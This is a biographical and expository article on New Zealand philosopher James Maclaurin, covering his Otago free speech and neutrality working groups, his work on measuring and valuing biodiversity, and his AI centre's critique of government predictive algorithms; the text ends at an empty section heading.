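# James Maclaurin: from philosophy of biology to AI policy at Otago

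## Education, university posts and work on free speech

James Maclaurin is a New Zealand philosopher who has spent most of his career at the University of Otago in Dunedin. He became known for his work in the philosophy of biology, especially *What Is Biodiversity?* (2008), written with Kim Sterelny. By 2018 he had turned to artificial intelligence, especially the algorithms governments use in making decisions about people. He directs Otago's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy, which dates from that year. More recently he has led two groups that wrote policy for the university, one on free speech and the other on institutional neutrality, a university's practice of taking no official side in political controversies outside its role or functions. He has done most of this work with others, and his colleague Charles Pigden calls him "the very model of a modern collaborative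 philosopher" in *Philosophical History*, an account of the Otago philosophy department.

According to Pigden, Maclaurin was the child of two medics, grew up in Dunedin and studied at Otago before leaving to become an actor. Pigden says he got good reviews but little pay, and returned to university as a mature student partly because philosophy seemed to pay better. His University of Otago profile lists a BA with honours (1992) and an MA (1994) from Victoria University of Wellington, and a PhD (1998) from the Research School of Social Sciences at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra.

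Maclaurin's MA was on scientific uses of mathematical information theory, which measures how much a signal reduces uncertainty, and his thesis was titled *Information in Evolution*. The publication list on the same profile dates the thesis to 1998, four years after the degree, but 1994 fits better with a doctorate finished in 1998. His doctoral thesis, *The metaphysics of biodiversity*, was on the same subject as his later book with Sterelny.

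Maclaurin taught at ANU, at the University of Melbourne and at Victoria, where he held a postdoctoral fellowship from the Marsden Fund, New Zealand's main public fund for basic research. He joined Otago's small philosophy department in 1999. It was the highest-scoring department in the country in 2003, when the government first graded university research for funding purposes, and again in 2007.

The Otago Daily Times' *Professorships for 14 university academics showing 'excellence'* lists Maclaurin among the new associate professors whose promotions took effect on 1 February, most likely in 2012. Pigden, whose history runs to about 2014, writes that he served two terms as head of department. He held the post around 2013, since an author note for a book of that year, on The Portobello Bookshop's *James Maclaurin* page, gives him the title of head. Pigden also describes a side project from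 this period, a mobile app called HelpMePublish that was meant to help academics find suitable journals and avoid common publishing mistakes.

The University of Otago gave him a teaching award in 2011 and promoted him to full professor from 1 February 2018, when he was already associate dean for research in the humanities. Announcing the promotion, the university called him "instrumental" in developing its Bachelor of Arts and Science, without describing his role. It also described a research interest that runs through much of his later career: how academic findings become public policy, in areas such as public health, marketing and ecology. *Professor James Maclaurin*, a December 2018 biography from the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), also lists a seat on the bioethics panel for Predator Free New Zealand 2050, the national campaign to eradicate introduced predators. He co-wrote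 a report on AI for ACOLA.

A former actor, he became Otago's Public Orator in 2019, giving formal speeches at university ceremonies. He also belongs to the Health Research Council, which administers government money for health research. The New Zealand Gazette's *Appointments to the Health Research Council of New Zealand* (2024) records that the Minister of Health appointed him for a term from 7 October 2024, apparently until 6 October 2027. Although he is a professor, he sits as a "non-researcher" member because the label refers to health research. Half of the council's ten members have a background in that field, and the others bring experience in areas such as law, management and community affairs.

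Maclaurin most likely gave up his salaried chair around the end of 2023 but stayed on as director of the Centre. The University of Otago's *Emeritus Professors* list shows that the University Council made him an emeritus professor, a title universities normally give to professors who retire, on 14 November 2023. It gives no retirement date. In July 2026 the Centre's page on the university's site still listed him as both director and associate dean, so that page may be out of date. The Health Research Council's *Council members* page is better evidence because it lists him as both an emeritus professor and the Centre's director. He still publishes, and PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists a 2026 paper on aviation policy with Elisabeth Ellis and James Higham.

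### The 2024 statement on free speech

Two months after Maclaurin became emeritus, the university asked him to convene a working group to write a statement on free speech. Halfway through the work, he explained the reasons for having a statement in an opinion piece for Otago Magazine (2024). One was political polarisation. Another was that the government planned to make every university adopt a code on free speech, and Otago preferred to think the matter through before it had to. He considered a third reason more important, that free speech is "the lifeblood of a university", a phrase that later appeared in the first line of the statement.

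The group had five other academics, from psychology, law, biochemistry, management and the school of Māori, Pacific and Indigenous studies, along with the president of the students' association. It invited all staff and students to come and talk or to write in, kept their responses confidential and reported them only in aggregate. Dozens came to meetings in Dunedin, Christchurch and Wellington, and others sent anything from short notes to long essays. Maclaurin also gave seminars in Dunedin and Wellington. The University of Otago later put the number of contributors in the hundreds.

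Maclaurin described academic freedom as "both more and less than free speech". He was answering the many people who told the group that universities do not need free speech because the Education Act already gives academics academic freedom. Academic freedom is a right to teach and research whatever an expert in a discipline judges important, but it extends only as far as that expertise and the scholarly standards of the discipline. Free speech, which New Zealanders have under the Bill of Rights Act, is the much wider freedom to say what one believes. A chemist who criticises the government's tax policy relies on free speech, as does a first-year student who challenges a lecturer, so a university that protected only academic freedom would not protect either of them.

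Maclaurin argued that Otago could not simply copy another university's text, because the two rights rest on New Zealand statutes that differ from the corresponding laws abroad. The group instead adapted passages from statements at Chicago, Oxford and Cambridge and from an Australian model code to fit local law. He also reported that even self-described free speech absolutists accepted some legal limits, such as those on defamation, threats and incitement to racial disharmony. Such limits were too numerous to list in a short document, so the group confined itself to lawful speech.

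The Senate, the university's main academic body, adopted the draft without changes, and the statement gives 9 July 2024 as its ratification date. In it, the university guarantees all members of its community, including visitors they invite, the right to put forward ideas "in the spirit of free and open enquiry". The university also promises not to restrict debate merely because some people find an idea offensive, unwise, immoral or wrong-headed.

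The university keeps some powers to restrict speech. It may stop speech that breaks the law, and it may regulate the time, place and manner of speech so that ordinary activities can go on. It also accepts no duty to give a platform to people outside its community whose way of advancing their ideas would "fundamentally undermine" its character as a place of higher learning. This last power is the least precise, since somebody has to judge what counts as undermining. But it applies only to outsiders, and under the guarantee, invited visitors count as members of the community. Members have a duty not to obstruct speakers, though they may condemn speakers' views as harshly as they like.

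Otago's statement "encourages" good-faith debate guided by manaakitaka (care and respect for others) but does not make it a condition of speaking. In June 2025, when Parliament was considering the planned law, the vice-chancellors' body, Universities New Zealand, called the statement "widely commended" in its *Submission on Freedom of Expression, 2025* (2025) and proposed a clause based on it. Under that clause, universities could take reasonable steps to *ensure* that speech was respectful, a power that Otago's statement does not give the university.

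### The 2025 statement on institutional neutrality

Maclaurin's second group grew out of a campus dispute over Gaza. Through 2024, staff and students held rallies calling on the university to condemn Israel's conduct of the war and adopt a boycott and divestment policy. In October, Otago Staff for Palestine brought a motion that the university do no business with organisations that trade with illegal Israeli settlements, suspend collaboration with Israeli universities and drop investments in firms complicit in violations of Palestinian rights.

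The Senate put the motion on hold until a working group on neutrality had finished its work, according to the Otago Daily Times' *More work needed on university neutrality*. Otago had long declined to take political positions, but the vice-chancellor, Grant Robertson, conceded that this stance had "no written policy foundation". Robertson, a former deputy prime minister, expected the group's report by the end of the year. The 25-page report came out in May 2025.

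The Council accepted its recommendations. Under the resulting statement, university leaders do not communicate institutional positions on controversial political topics unless the issue directly affects the university's role or functions. "Leaders" means anyone who manages a unit, including heads of department and the vice-chancellor. The rule does not cover scholarly work or anything a manager says outside work.

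The exceptions are broad. As examples of its functions the university lists:

- its duties under Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori chiefs and the British Crown
- the wellbeing and safety of the people who work and study there
- equity
- sustainability
- its finances, and how it is regulated
- investing ethically

Five strategic plans and frameworks, including those on Māori, Pacific, equity and sustainability goals, are fully exempt. When the university takes a position under an exception, it promises to acknowledge disagreement among its members where appropriate.

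James Kierstead (2025), in *A new approach to neutrality*, a sarcastic column for the New Zealand Initiative, a Wellington think tank, argued that these exceptions defeat the purpose of the rule because they cover the subjects people argue about most. His main evidence was a 2022 survey by the Free Speech Union, a campaign group, in which half of the academics who replied did not feel free to discuss the Treaty. That figure may overstate the problem, since people with a grievance are probably more likely to answer. Universities New Zealand pointed out that the union's survey a year later drew replies from only 2.8 per cent of the 16,000 people invited. Jonathan Ayling, writing for the union in *University at fork in road on neutrality*, made the same complaint more gently. He credited Otago with being the first New Zealand university to issue a formal statement of this kind, but warned that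 the exceptions might undermine it.

In the University of Otago announcement, Robertson said the working group favoured neutrality because a university that takes a side puts people who disagree in a difficult position and may have a "chilling effect" on them and their work. He quoted a senior academic who had told the group that "the University is neutral, so that we do not have to be".

Kierstead's objection applies to these exceptions too, because an official line on the Treaty or on equity could discourage dissent as much as an official line on Gaza. The better defence of the exceptions is that the university cannot avoid acting on these matters. It has legal duties, invests money and looks after students, and it can hardly do any of this without explaining itself. That defence works well for the Treaty and for finance, but less well for "sustainability" and "equity", which are broad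 enough to cover a good deal of national politics. Universities New Zealand has asked Parliament to write a similar list into law.

Others thought the statement too timid. Otago Staff for Palestine told the student magazine Critic Te Ārohi that it was "vague and uninspiring", though they found the full report from Maclaurin's group much clearer. The Tertiary Education Union's *political neutrality is contrary to academic freedom* rejects the whole approach, arguing that speaking out as an institution is part of a university's role as critic and conscience of society. The campaigners did get an ethical investment policy, which Maclaurin's group had recommended along with a policy on procurement. The university published the investment policy on 3 July 2026, according to Critic Te Ārohi's *University Publishes Ethical Investment Policy*.

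### The vice-chancellor's email

By then the neutrality rule had faced its first serious test, when Robertson was accused of breaking it. In May 2026 a bill to define "woman" and "man" in law by biological sex passed its first reading in Parliament. Robertson mentioned it in one of his regular emails to students, shortly before exams. The text appears in a news report, *Uni denies Grant Robertson breached neutrality rules over 'man' and 'woman' definitions* (Tomsett, 2026). Robertson wrote that the bill would upset many people at Otago, particularly trans, intersex and non-binary people and those close to them. He added, "At a personal level, I find this legislation to be unnecessary and disturbing." He then said that the university remained firmly committed to respect and inclusion, and pointed students to support services.

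The Free Speech Union argued that a vice-chancellor speaks for the university when he signs an opinion with his title and sends it through the university's own channels. It did not object to the offer of support. In *A test case for universities*, also for the New Zealand Initiative, Michael Johnston (2026) noted that Robertson had moved from a personal view to an institutional commitment in consecutive sentences, so readers could easily think the university opposed the bill. Neutrality was by then law as well as university policy, because the Education and Training Amendment Act 2025 required universities not to take public positions on matters that do not directly concern their role or functions. Johnston accepted that the end of a fees-free year of study, which the email also criticised, did concern the university directly, but he thought Robertson had gone too far in telling students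 that the Budget shifted costs onto them.

The university replied that the email plainly marked the view as personal and separate from the university's position. It also pointed out that student wellbeing is one of the functions on which the statement lets it speak. The blog post *neutrality has become far rights weapon* (2026) relied on the point about student wellbeing and accused the critics of portraying ordinary care for vulnerable students as aggression.

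The two answers, that the view was only Robertson's own and that the wellbeing exception covered it, are hard to reconcile because either would make the other unnecessary. The first fits the statement's wording better, since the statement bars "institutional positions" and does not forbid a manager to have opinions at work. However, the only communications it expressly exempts are scholarly ones and those outside work, and an all-student email is neither. The critics have the stronger argument about the reasoning behind the rule. A student who supports the bill and reads in an official email that the head of the university finds it disturbing is in just the difficult position that Robertson described in 2025.

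The wellbeing answer is the riskier one for the university to rely on. Most contested social legislation upsets some group of students, and if that were enough to bring a bill within the university's functions, Kierstead's objection would be right. Wellbeing could be read more narrowly, to cover offering support but not judging the bill, but the statement does not say this explicitly. Johnston complained that the Act has no meaningful penalty for a breach. The union said it would write to the chair of the University Council, which had adopted the statement a year earlier, to ask what the council intended to do.

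## Biodiversity and other work in the philosophy of biology

Maclaurin's early papers, whose abstracts appear on PhilPeople, are about how biologists should describe evolution. *Reinventing Molecular Weismannism* (1998) continued his MA work on information. Molecular Weismannism is the principle that, as an organism develops, DNA causes the production of both DNA and protein, but protein never causes the production of DNA. Two familiar ideas depend on this principle, that natural selection acts on genes and that some traits are genetic and others are not. Maclaurin examined the principle in light of newer work on development. As his title suggests, he wanted to keep the principle but restate it in terms of information.

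In *The Resurrection of Innateness* (2002), Maclaurin asks whether it still makes sense to call a trait innate. The word seems to imply that we can work out how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from the environment, which is doubtful because the two causes are not independent. He nevertheless thought that both philosophy and science still needed to talk about traits that seem inherent in a population.

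*The Good, the Bad and the Impossible* (2003) deals with possible biological forms, including those no organism has ever had. Philosophers disagree about how much we can learn by imagining what might exist. Maclaurin argued that we cannot avoid such reasoning altogether, because rational decisions depend on it. Biologists reason this way when they map the possible shapes of a shell and ask why evolution has produced only some of them. Such maps became important in his book on biodiversity.

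### *What Is Biodiversity?*

The word "biodiversity" dates from the mid-1980s, when many biologists were worried about extinctions. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity defines it as variability among living things, including diversity within species, between species and of ecosystems. This definition covers almost any difference between two organisms, so it is little help in deciding which of two forests is more diverse.

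In *What Is Biodiversity?*, Maclaurin and Sterelny (2008) examined the kinds of variety that matter in different parts of biology and concluded that there is "not just one biodiversity but many".

They began with species because biologists usually measure diversity by counting them. *In defence of biodiversity* (Burch-Brown and Archer, 2017) summarises the argument. Within one widespread and variable species, such as the common brushtail possum, animals from different populations can interbreed, so the differences between them can disappear. Separate species do not mix in this way, so the differences between them are more likely to survive minor ecological change. A list of species is therefore a fairly good record of the lasting variety in a region, and of the variation available for evolution there.

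However, a species count ignores how different the species are from one another. Burch-Brown and Archer compare a community of three maple species with one made up of a maple, a pine and a frog. Both contain three species, but the second is plainly more diverse. A count also ignores abundance, so a wetland where two species have crowded out nearly everything else can score as high as one where many species are common.

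Maclaurin and Sterelny therefore looked at other kinds of diversity, including diversity of form, which biologists call disparity. The book discusses the dispute over how much animals' bodies differed from one another in the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago. Counting species cannot settle that dispute.

Organisms also differ in how they develop. In some, one part of the body can change without disturbing the rest, which may make it easier for new forms to evolve. Two groups with the same number of species today could therefore differ in how much variety they can produce later.

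Ecological diversity raises a different problem, because it is unclear whether a community is a thing in its own right. Describing the populations may be enough if a community is only a set of populations living in the same place, but if it has properties of its own, the variety of communities is something extra to measure. Ancestry also matters, since a species with no close living relatives represents a long stretch of evolution that no other species shares.

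These kinds of diversity do not always rise and fall together. The authors wrote that for any two wetlands, one way of comparing them will make the first more diverse and another will make the second more diverse. They still thought a list of species, informed by evolutionary history, was a good general guide for conservation planners. Using such a list is consistent with there being many biodiversities, as long as planners remember that the list is a stand-in.

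Burch-Brown and Archer think the book relies too much on species counts. For example, plants of one species may flower at different times, and this variation could save a population if climate change shifts the season when its pollinators fly. A species count does not measure that variation. Islands often have many distinctive species but small populations with little genetic variety, so a high count there can hide a high risk of extinction. The book says that counts are sometimes inadequate, so the disagreement is mostly about how often they are.

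### Units, differences and the tree of life

Maclaurin and Sterelny proposed to measure diversity by dividing life into natural units, usually species, and then measuring how different those units are. They preferred to measure differences in form rather than differences in ancestry.

One tool for the second step is a morphospace, an abstract space whose dimensions are measurable features of form. A biologist could plot snail shells on one axis for how quickly the coil widens and another for how far it drops with each turn. Each species becomes a point, and the distance between two points represents their difference in shape. The group's diversity is then the average distance between its points, or the area they cover. The plot also has empty regions, and biologists can ask whether shells of those shapes are impossible or have just never evolved.

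A morphospace only works for organisms that share the features on its axes, so an oak can't be placed in a morphospace for shells. Maclaurin and Sterelny did not think a single morphospace could cover all of life, because its dimensions have to come from real characteristics of fairly closely related species.

Another problem is how to combine the two steps. One pond might have ten species of snail that look much alike, and another might have four that look very different. The method doesn't specify how many extra species would make up for a given loss of difference. Gregory Morgan made this objection in 2009, a year after the book came out.

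Morgan returned to it in *Evaluating Maclaurin and Sterelny's conception of biodiversity* (2010), where he applied their approach to microbes. Bacteria often pass genes to bacteria that are not their offspring. This makes species a much less obvious choice of unit and turns the family tree into a network, in which distance in ancestry is hard to define. Morgan thought morphospaces were at least as attractive for microbes as for plants and animals, but studying microbes gave him no new way to put units and differences on a common scale. Microbes are also a problem for the book's argument about species, which depends on lineages staying separate once they have split.

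Phylogenetic diversity, which the biologist Daniel Faith introduced in 1992, is a single number: the total length of the branches that connect a set of species on the evolutionary tree. If three species are joined at one node by branches of length 1, their phylogenetic diversity is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If two other species are joined by branches of length 5, theirs is 5 + 5 = 10. The smaller set is more diverse by this measure, although a count of species would rank it lower.

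Faith chose branch length to estimate how many different features a set of species has. New features evolve along the branches, and species share the features they inherited from a common ancestor. If features appear at a steady rate, a set of species with a greater total branch length should have more of them. Biologists can therefore make the estimate without listing the features, most of which they have not described.

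In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biodiversity* entry, Faith says the 2008 book misreads his measure. Maclaurin and Sterelny treated it as another case of units and differences, with species as the units and depth of ancestry as the difference. Faith replies that he counts features as the units, and that species are only what biologists observe. He therefore sees no trade-off between the number of species and the size of their differences, since both matter only because they add features.

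This seems right as a description of the measure. But the trade-off disappears only because the measure assumes that every feature counts equally and that branch length is a good guide to how many features there are.

### Option value

Maclaurin and Sterelny also asked why anyone should conserve this variety. They found it hard to defend the idea that biodiversity is valuable in itself, and preferred an argument from option value, which is the value of keeping something available because it may prove useful in ways not yet known. Some species will probably turn out to matter a great deal, for medicine or for the working of an ecosystem, but we do not know which. They argued that the sensible policy is therefore to keep "as rich and representative a sample as possible". Ten very similar beetles would be a poor sample, because the others would probably share any use that one of them has.

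They tested the argument on three cases: evolutionary history, ecology, and bioprospecting (the search for useful chemicals and genes in wild species). They were cautious about bioprospecting, whose value some earlier predictions had overestimated.

Maier (2012), in *Theories of Biodiversity Value*, a chapter of his book *What's So Good About Biodiversity?*, objected that option value in economics is instead a premium, the extra amount people would pay, above what they expect to gain from a thing, to be sure of having it later. Showing that biodiversity has such a premium would require estimates of how reliable the supply is, how much people dislike risk and what they would pay, which Maclaurin and Sterelny did not give. According to Maier, the premium can even be negative, because conservation has a definite cost and an uncertain return.

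Maier also doubted that variety is a good way to get useful species. People cultivate about 7,000 of an estimated 320,000 kinds of plant, or roughly 2 per cent, and most species that people rely on for food would survive a general decline in biodiversity. Variety also includes harmful species, and by some estimates there are four parasitic species for every free-living one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defends Maclaurin and Sterelny against Maier. According to the entry, Maier was thinking of the option value of particular resources, whereas Maclaurin and Sterelny were writing about variety as a whole. On this account, variety has value now because we already care about future generations and variety keeps their options open, so nobody has to calculate what the future benefits will be worth.

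This reply draws on Faith's own theory. Faith's *Biodiversity*, a draft of the entry on the Australian Museum's website, confirms that he wrote it. Maier had criticised him on the same point as Maclaurin and Sterelny. The reply shows that something can be worth keeping before anyone has put a price on it, but it does not help a government decide how much to spend, and it does not answer the point about parasites.

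Maclaurin himself later gave up the argument from option value. In *The Value of Phylogenetic Diversity* (2016), he and the philosopher Christopher Lean objected that it ties the worth of biodiversity to what ordinary consumers would pay for it, when people are bad at reasoning about risk and most know little biology. To prepare for an uncertain future, they argued, it is better to use the best available evidence about likely outcomes than consumers' guesses. Their new argument was that conserving biodiversity will on average lead to better outcomes for people, and perhaps for other creatures that can suffer.

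Lean and Maclaurin accepted much of what Maier said about the economics, but not his conclusion. They replied that only a tiny proportion of species seriously threaten people, and that many weeds and pests do no harm in their native habitats. They imagined a button that would destroy every species not known to be of special value to humanity, and thought it would be irrational to press it.

Maier could answer that very useful species are rare too. But people can seek out a useful species and spread it around the world, and can often leave a harmful one where it is, so the benefits and harms do not simply cancel out. Lean and Maclaurin admitted that they could not say how large the benefit would be, or whether the money would do more good if spent on fighting disease. They also noted that Faith's position was close to theirs, although he still called it option value.

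A more recent objection, repeated by Saltz and Cohen (2025) in *On the normative roles of biodiversity and naturalness in conservation*, is that option value is becoming irrelevant as scientists learn to engineer biological products themselves. That could weaken the case for keeping wild species as a source of drugs, but it applies less to other unforeseen benefits, such as ecotourism, one of Lean and Maclaurin's examples.

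### The case for a general measure

Maclaurin's position on measurement also changed in his chapter with Lean. The 2008 book favoured measuring differences by form and warned against looking for a unified measure. The chapter argues that conservation needs a general measure, and that the best one is some kind of phylogenetic diversity.

They accepted that many measures are useful for particular jobs. Someone trying to save a species from extinction, for example, should look at its genetic diversity. But a government may have to choose between a national park, a fishery and an endangered species, and the measures that suit each cannot be compared directly. Adding up every available measure would not help, because the data are always incomplete and any choice of weights would be arbitrary. So they kept the book's pluralism for local work and reserved the single measure for large-scale decisions.

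Their choice of measure follows from their reason for conserving biodiversity. If we cannot predict which features of living things will matter, we should try to save as many different features as possible. No one can directly measure variety of form across humans, fungi and tardigrades, because no morphospace contains all three, but they all have a place on the same evolutionary tree.

This depends on whether phylogenetic diversity is a good guide to features. Faith describes some of the best evidence, a 2007 study by Forest and colleagues of nearly 900 plant genera in the Cape region of South Africa. They knew which genera people use for food, medicine and other purposes, and found that someone without this knowledge could have protected those uses well by choosing sets of plants with high phylogenetic diversity. This is close to the situation in the argument, where nobody knows in advance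 what will be useful. But the study covers only one region and one kind of organism, and Lean and Maclaurin quote sceptics who think the general case has so far largely failed.

They also saw a problem with measuring branch length by the number of traits that have changed. Comparing distant groups this way assumes that there is a correct way to count traits and that all traits are equally important. The evolution of human thought would have to count the same as an equal number of changes in a fungus. They considered it safer to measure branches in time, or to use only the pattern of branching. They said that lineages that merge or exchange genes are exceptions across most of the tree, a claim that is easier to accept for animals than for the microbes Morgan had in mind.

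Conservationists use phylogenetic diversity, although less than its supporters would like. The Zoological Society of London's EDGE of Existence programme gives priority to species that are both endangered and only distantly related to other living species. In 2019 IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, used the measure to judge how well the world was preserving options for the future. *Phylogenetic diversity in conservation*, a 2023 review, gives the same rationale as Lean and Maclaurin, that the underlying aim is to conserve a variety of features. It cites their chapter and the 2008 book as sources on the difficulties of claiming that biodiversity is valuable in itself.

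### Whether to keep the concept

The philosopher Carlos Santana drew a more radical conclusion from the fact that there are many kinds of diversity. In a 2014 paper he argued that biologists and conservationists should stop using the concept of biodiversity. Darwin's finches illustrate his scientific objection. They score high on species diversity but low on two other kinds, because they look much alike and evolved only recently from a common ancestor. Santana argued that if the different kinds are so loosely connected, scientists should name the one they mean.

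He also objected that much of what people care about in nature is not variety, and that some variety is not worth having. He concluded that conservationists should aim directly at whatever is valuable in each place.

Burch-Brown and Archer defended the concept of biodiversity. They suggested that the various kinds of diversity might cluster often enough to count as one natural kind, or that very different ecosystems might share the general property of being varied. Their main argument was that biologists need the concept to explain things. They quoted Alfred Russel Wallace, who said in 1908 that he and Darwin had been keen beetle collectors, and that the endless variety of beetles had impressed them. On value, they replied that biodiversity is only one of several reasons to protect nature, so it does not have to account for all of them.

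Santana answered in 2018 that no known mechanism would link the different kinds of diversity. He wrote that Wallace was curious about variety of form in particular, and that modern research is just as specific. In a well-known series of grassland experiments, plots with more plant species had steadier growth from year to year. The experiments linked steady growth specifically to the number of species, though ecologists often describe this as biodiversity making ecosystems stable.

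Santana seems to be right about how such explanations work, but his argument is less of a problem for Maclaurin and Sterelny, who already thought there were many biodiversities. They disagree with him mainly about how well one kind can stand in for the others. They thought a list of species was a good guide to the other kinds much of the time, while he thinks the correlations are too weak. That is a question for field biologists, and the answer may vary from place to place. Santana's objection about value is weaker, because nobody has to claim that variety is the only thing worth conserving.

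Maclaurin discussed realism about biodiversity in "Is Biodiversity a Natural Quality?", a chapter in Garson, Plutynski and Sarkar's *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Biodiversity* (2017), which also includes chapters by Faith and Santana. Santana counts Maclaurin's view as realist, meaning that it holds biodiversity to be a real feature of the living world and more than a useful shorthand. Lean, who is also a realist and so an opponent of Santana's position, drafted the text on that position for Faith's encyclopedia entry.

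In a doctoral thesis, Davis (2024) disputes that biodiversity is a purely objective property, arguing that applying the concept depends partly on value judgements. A realist could accept some of this, because people's values may decide which differences are worth measuring, but once they have chosen, it is still a matter of fact which of two forests has more of them.

Saltz and Cohen agree with the 2008 book that the measures of biodiversity do not fit on one scale. They keep "biodiversity" as an umbrella term for those measures, but they think the real goal of conservation is naturalness, or freedom from human interference, and that the measures are a way to check progress towards it. *Value pluralism supports portfolio approaches in conservation* (2026) departs further from Lean and Maclaurin's position by rejecting the idea that conservation must serve one fundamental value. It concedes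 that a single objective makes decisions easier, which was Lean and Maclaurin's main reason for wanting a general measure.

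## The Otago AI centre and its advice to government

Maclaurin began working on artificial intelligence with computer scientists and lawyers. He and the computer scientist Alistair Knott helped found Otago's AI and Society Group, which discussed AI's social effects. Another Otago computer scientist, Brendan McCane, now sits on the Centre's steering committee. Maclaurin's University of Otago profile describes him as broadly a techno-optimist, but one who thinks AI systems must be open to examination so that people can find their biases.

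In January 2017 the university announced a larger study, the Artificial Intelligence and Law in New Zealand Project. Maclaurin and Knott led it with Colin Gavaghan, a lawyer who specialises in medicine and new technology. The New Zealand Law Foundation, a charity that funds legal research, gave the project $432,217. The project also employed John Zerilli, a philosopher and lawyer, and Joy Liddicoat, a specialist in human rights and technology.

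The Centre followed in May 2018. The University of Otago's *Otago experts welcome invitation to work with Government on AI framework* (2018) named Gavaghan and Maclaurin as the Centre's heads and Knott as a founding member. Gibb's newspaper report of the launch, *Call to heed concerns over AI technology*, called Gavaghan and Maclaurin co-directors. Gavaghan has since become Professor of Digital Futures at the University of Bristol, and Knott has moved to Victoria University of Wellington. Both are still on the steering committee, but Maclaurin is now the only director.

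In RNZ's *The era of artificial intelligence in New Zealand* (2018), Maclaurin explained why New Zealand should have its own centre. The European Union had just brought in its data protection rules, and Facebook and Google have to listen to it because it is "a very big player". New Zealand cannot count on companies listening to it, so he thought the country needed its own people to advise on what would work there.

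The Otago group began with the public sector, although they thought the big technology companies needed regulating more urgently. Their main reason was that a small country can still control what its own government does. Governments and companies also use much the same techniques, so lessons from one would help with the other.

### The 2018 proposal and the stocktake

In April 2018 the immigration minister, Iain Lees-Galloway, suspended a tool for estimating the harms and costs of letting an individual overstayer remain in the country. Officials had been developing it for 18 months, and he had only just learned of it. Immigration New Zealand denied that the tool amounted to ethnic profiling.

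In *Where did it algo wrong?*, a post on the politics blog Pundit, Knott, Maclaurin and Zerilli used the case to argue for an agency to oversee predictive algorithms in publicly funded bodies. A predictive algorithm uses past data to estimate something unknown about a new case, such as a person's risk of reoffending. They thought such tools were valuable, but it was not clear that anyone knew how many the government had. The public had been told that the immigration tool was "just an Excel spreadsheet", which explained very little because many different algorithms can run in Excel.

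The agency would publish a full list of the tools, with the inputs, outputs and learning technique of each. It would report how often each tool was right, whether it was biased against any social group, whether its decisions could be explained and how agencies trained staff to use it. The authors imagined a mainly advisory body, perhaps inside Statistics New Zealand or the Department of Internal Affairs. Gavaghan, quoted in Scoop's *Time to consider a regulatory body on AI* (2018), complained that the public learned about these systems mainly from media "exposés".

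The government did not set up the agency in response, but within two weeks Clare Curran, the minister for government digital services, said she would formalise a relationship with the technology law centre that Gavaghan already directed at Otago. The new Centre grew out of discussions about that relationship. Maclaurin was a signatory to the resulting memorandum of understanding with the Department of Internal Affairs. DX Talks' *New Zealand's AI Landscape* says the memorandum covers research into the social, ethical and legal effects of AI. The University of Otago's *AI rules and realities* says the Centre began examining how ministries and Crown entities used AI, with a view to developing an ethical framework.

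In October 2018, Internal Affairs and Statistics New Zealand published a stocktake of 32 algorithms at 14 agencies. It drew on the agencies' self-assessments. Data.govt.nz's *Algorithm assessment report* states that all the algorithms were part of policies that "deliver clear public benefit".

The Otago group welcomed the stocktake, but Maclaurin pointed out that a list is very different from an audit. In Scoop's *Stock-take of AI in government a great start*, he noted that the stocktake contained almost nothing on how accurate the tools were, what kinds of mistakes they made or whether those mistakes affected some groups more than others. He also asked whether an agency should use a tool that leaves the average person better off but a few people much worse off. The stocktake's cost-benefit language could not settle that question, because an average doesn't show losses to individuals.

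### The 2019 report on government algorithms

The project's own study, *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand*, came out in May 2019. Gavaghan, Knott, Maclaurin, Zerilli and Liddicoat wrote it. They avoided defining AI and concentrated on predictive models, which they traced to the tables insurers drew up in the eighteenth century. They thought accuracy, bias and explanation raised much the same problems whether a model was a simple regression or a neural network.

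They looked most closely at criminal justice. RoC*RoI, which government psychologists developed in the mid-1990s, estimates an offender's risk of reconviction and imprisonment from facts such as the number of past sentences and time spent out of prison. Judges and the Parole Board have received its scores, which also help decide who can enter rehabilitation programmes.

The Youth Offending Risk Screening Tool is much simpler. It is a tick-box police form that an officer scores by hand. An outside review had found it reliable for managing young offenders' cases, but before the 2017 election the National Party proposed using it to help choose which of them to send to "boot camps". The form does not ask about ethnicity, but it covers matters such as family history, which in New Zealand are partly a proxy for being Māori. It also counts family violence and the behaviour of friends, so critics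 said the policy would punish young people for what others had done.

Outside criminal justice, the main example was a new system at the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the state's no-fault injury insurer. One model estimates how likely staff would be to approve a claim, and another estimates how complex the claim is. The system then either accepts the claim or passes it to a person. ACC expected about 90 per cent of claims to be simple enough for the system to handle.

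The authors' main complaint about accuracy was that nobody outside government could easily check it. They noted that many fields accept a tool that scores 0.7 on a common measure, the "area under the curve". Roughly, given one person who will reoffend and one who won't, such a tool gives the first a higher score 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The authors also rejected the idea that tools for handing out help need less scrutiny than tools for punishing people, because an inaccurate tool for handing out help will miss many of those who need it.

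Their discussion of bias focused on the fact that there are several reasonable definitions of fairness, and a tool often cannot meet them all. Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 people, 400 of the first and 200 of the second will reoffend. A tool's ratings mean the same thing in both groups, in that 60 per cent of the people it rates as high risk reoffend, and 10 per cent of those it rates as low risk. To achieve this, it must rate 600 people as high risk in the first group and 200 in the second. It then wrongly rates as high risk 40 per cent of the people in the first group who will not reoffend (240 of 600), but only 10 per cent of those in the second (80 of 800).

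Removing ethnicity from the data would not solve this. The authors recommended that each agency decide which kind of fairness suits its purpose. They also noted that the government's stocktake had found little, if any, sign that agencies had consulted Māori about algorithms that affected them.

New Zealanders already have a legal right to reasons for official decisions, under section 23 of the Official Information Act. Where a model is too complex to follow, the authors wanted agencies to add an explanation system, often a second, simpler model trained to imitate the first one's answers in similar cases. They also wanted agencies to build their tools in-house or buy them on terms that allow public inspection. In the University of Otago's *Regulator needed to avoid risks in government AI use* (2019), Maclaurin said New Zealand had tended to build its own tools and should continue to do so.

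The authors were more sceptical than the government about human oversight. They warned that a human in the loop who approves the machine's output could be a "regulatory placebo", because people come to trust a machine that is usually right. When Parliament gives an official the power to decide something, the official generally has to make the decision, so one who always follows the algorithm may be breaking the law. An agency could ask Parliament for permission to automate, but the authors thought it should do so only where the tool was clearly better than people.

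### The regulator they proposed

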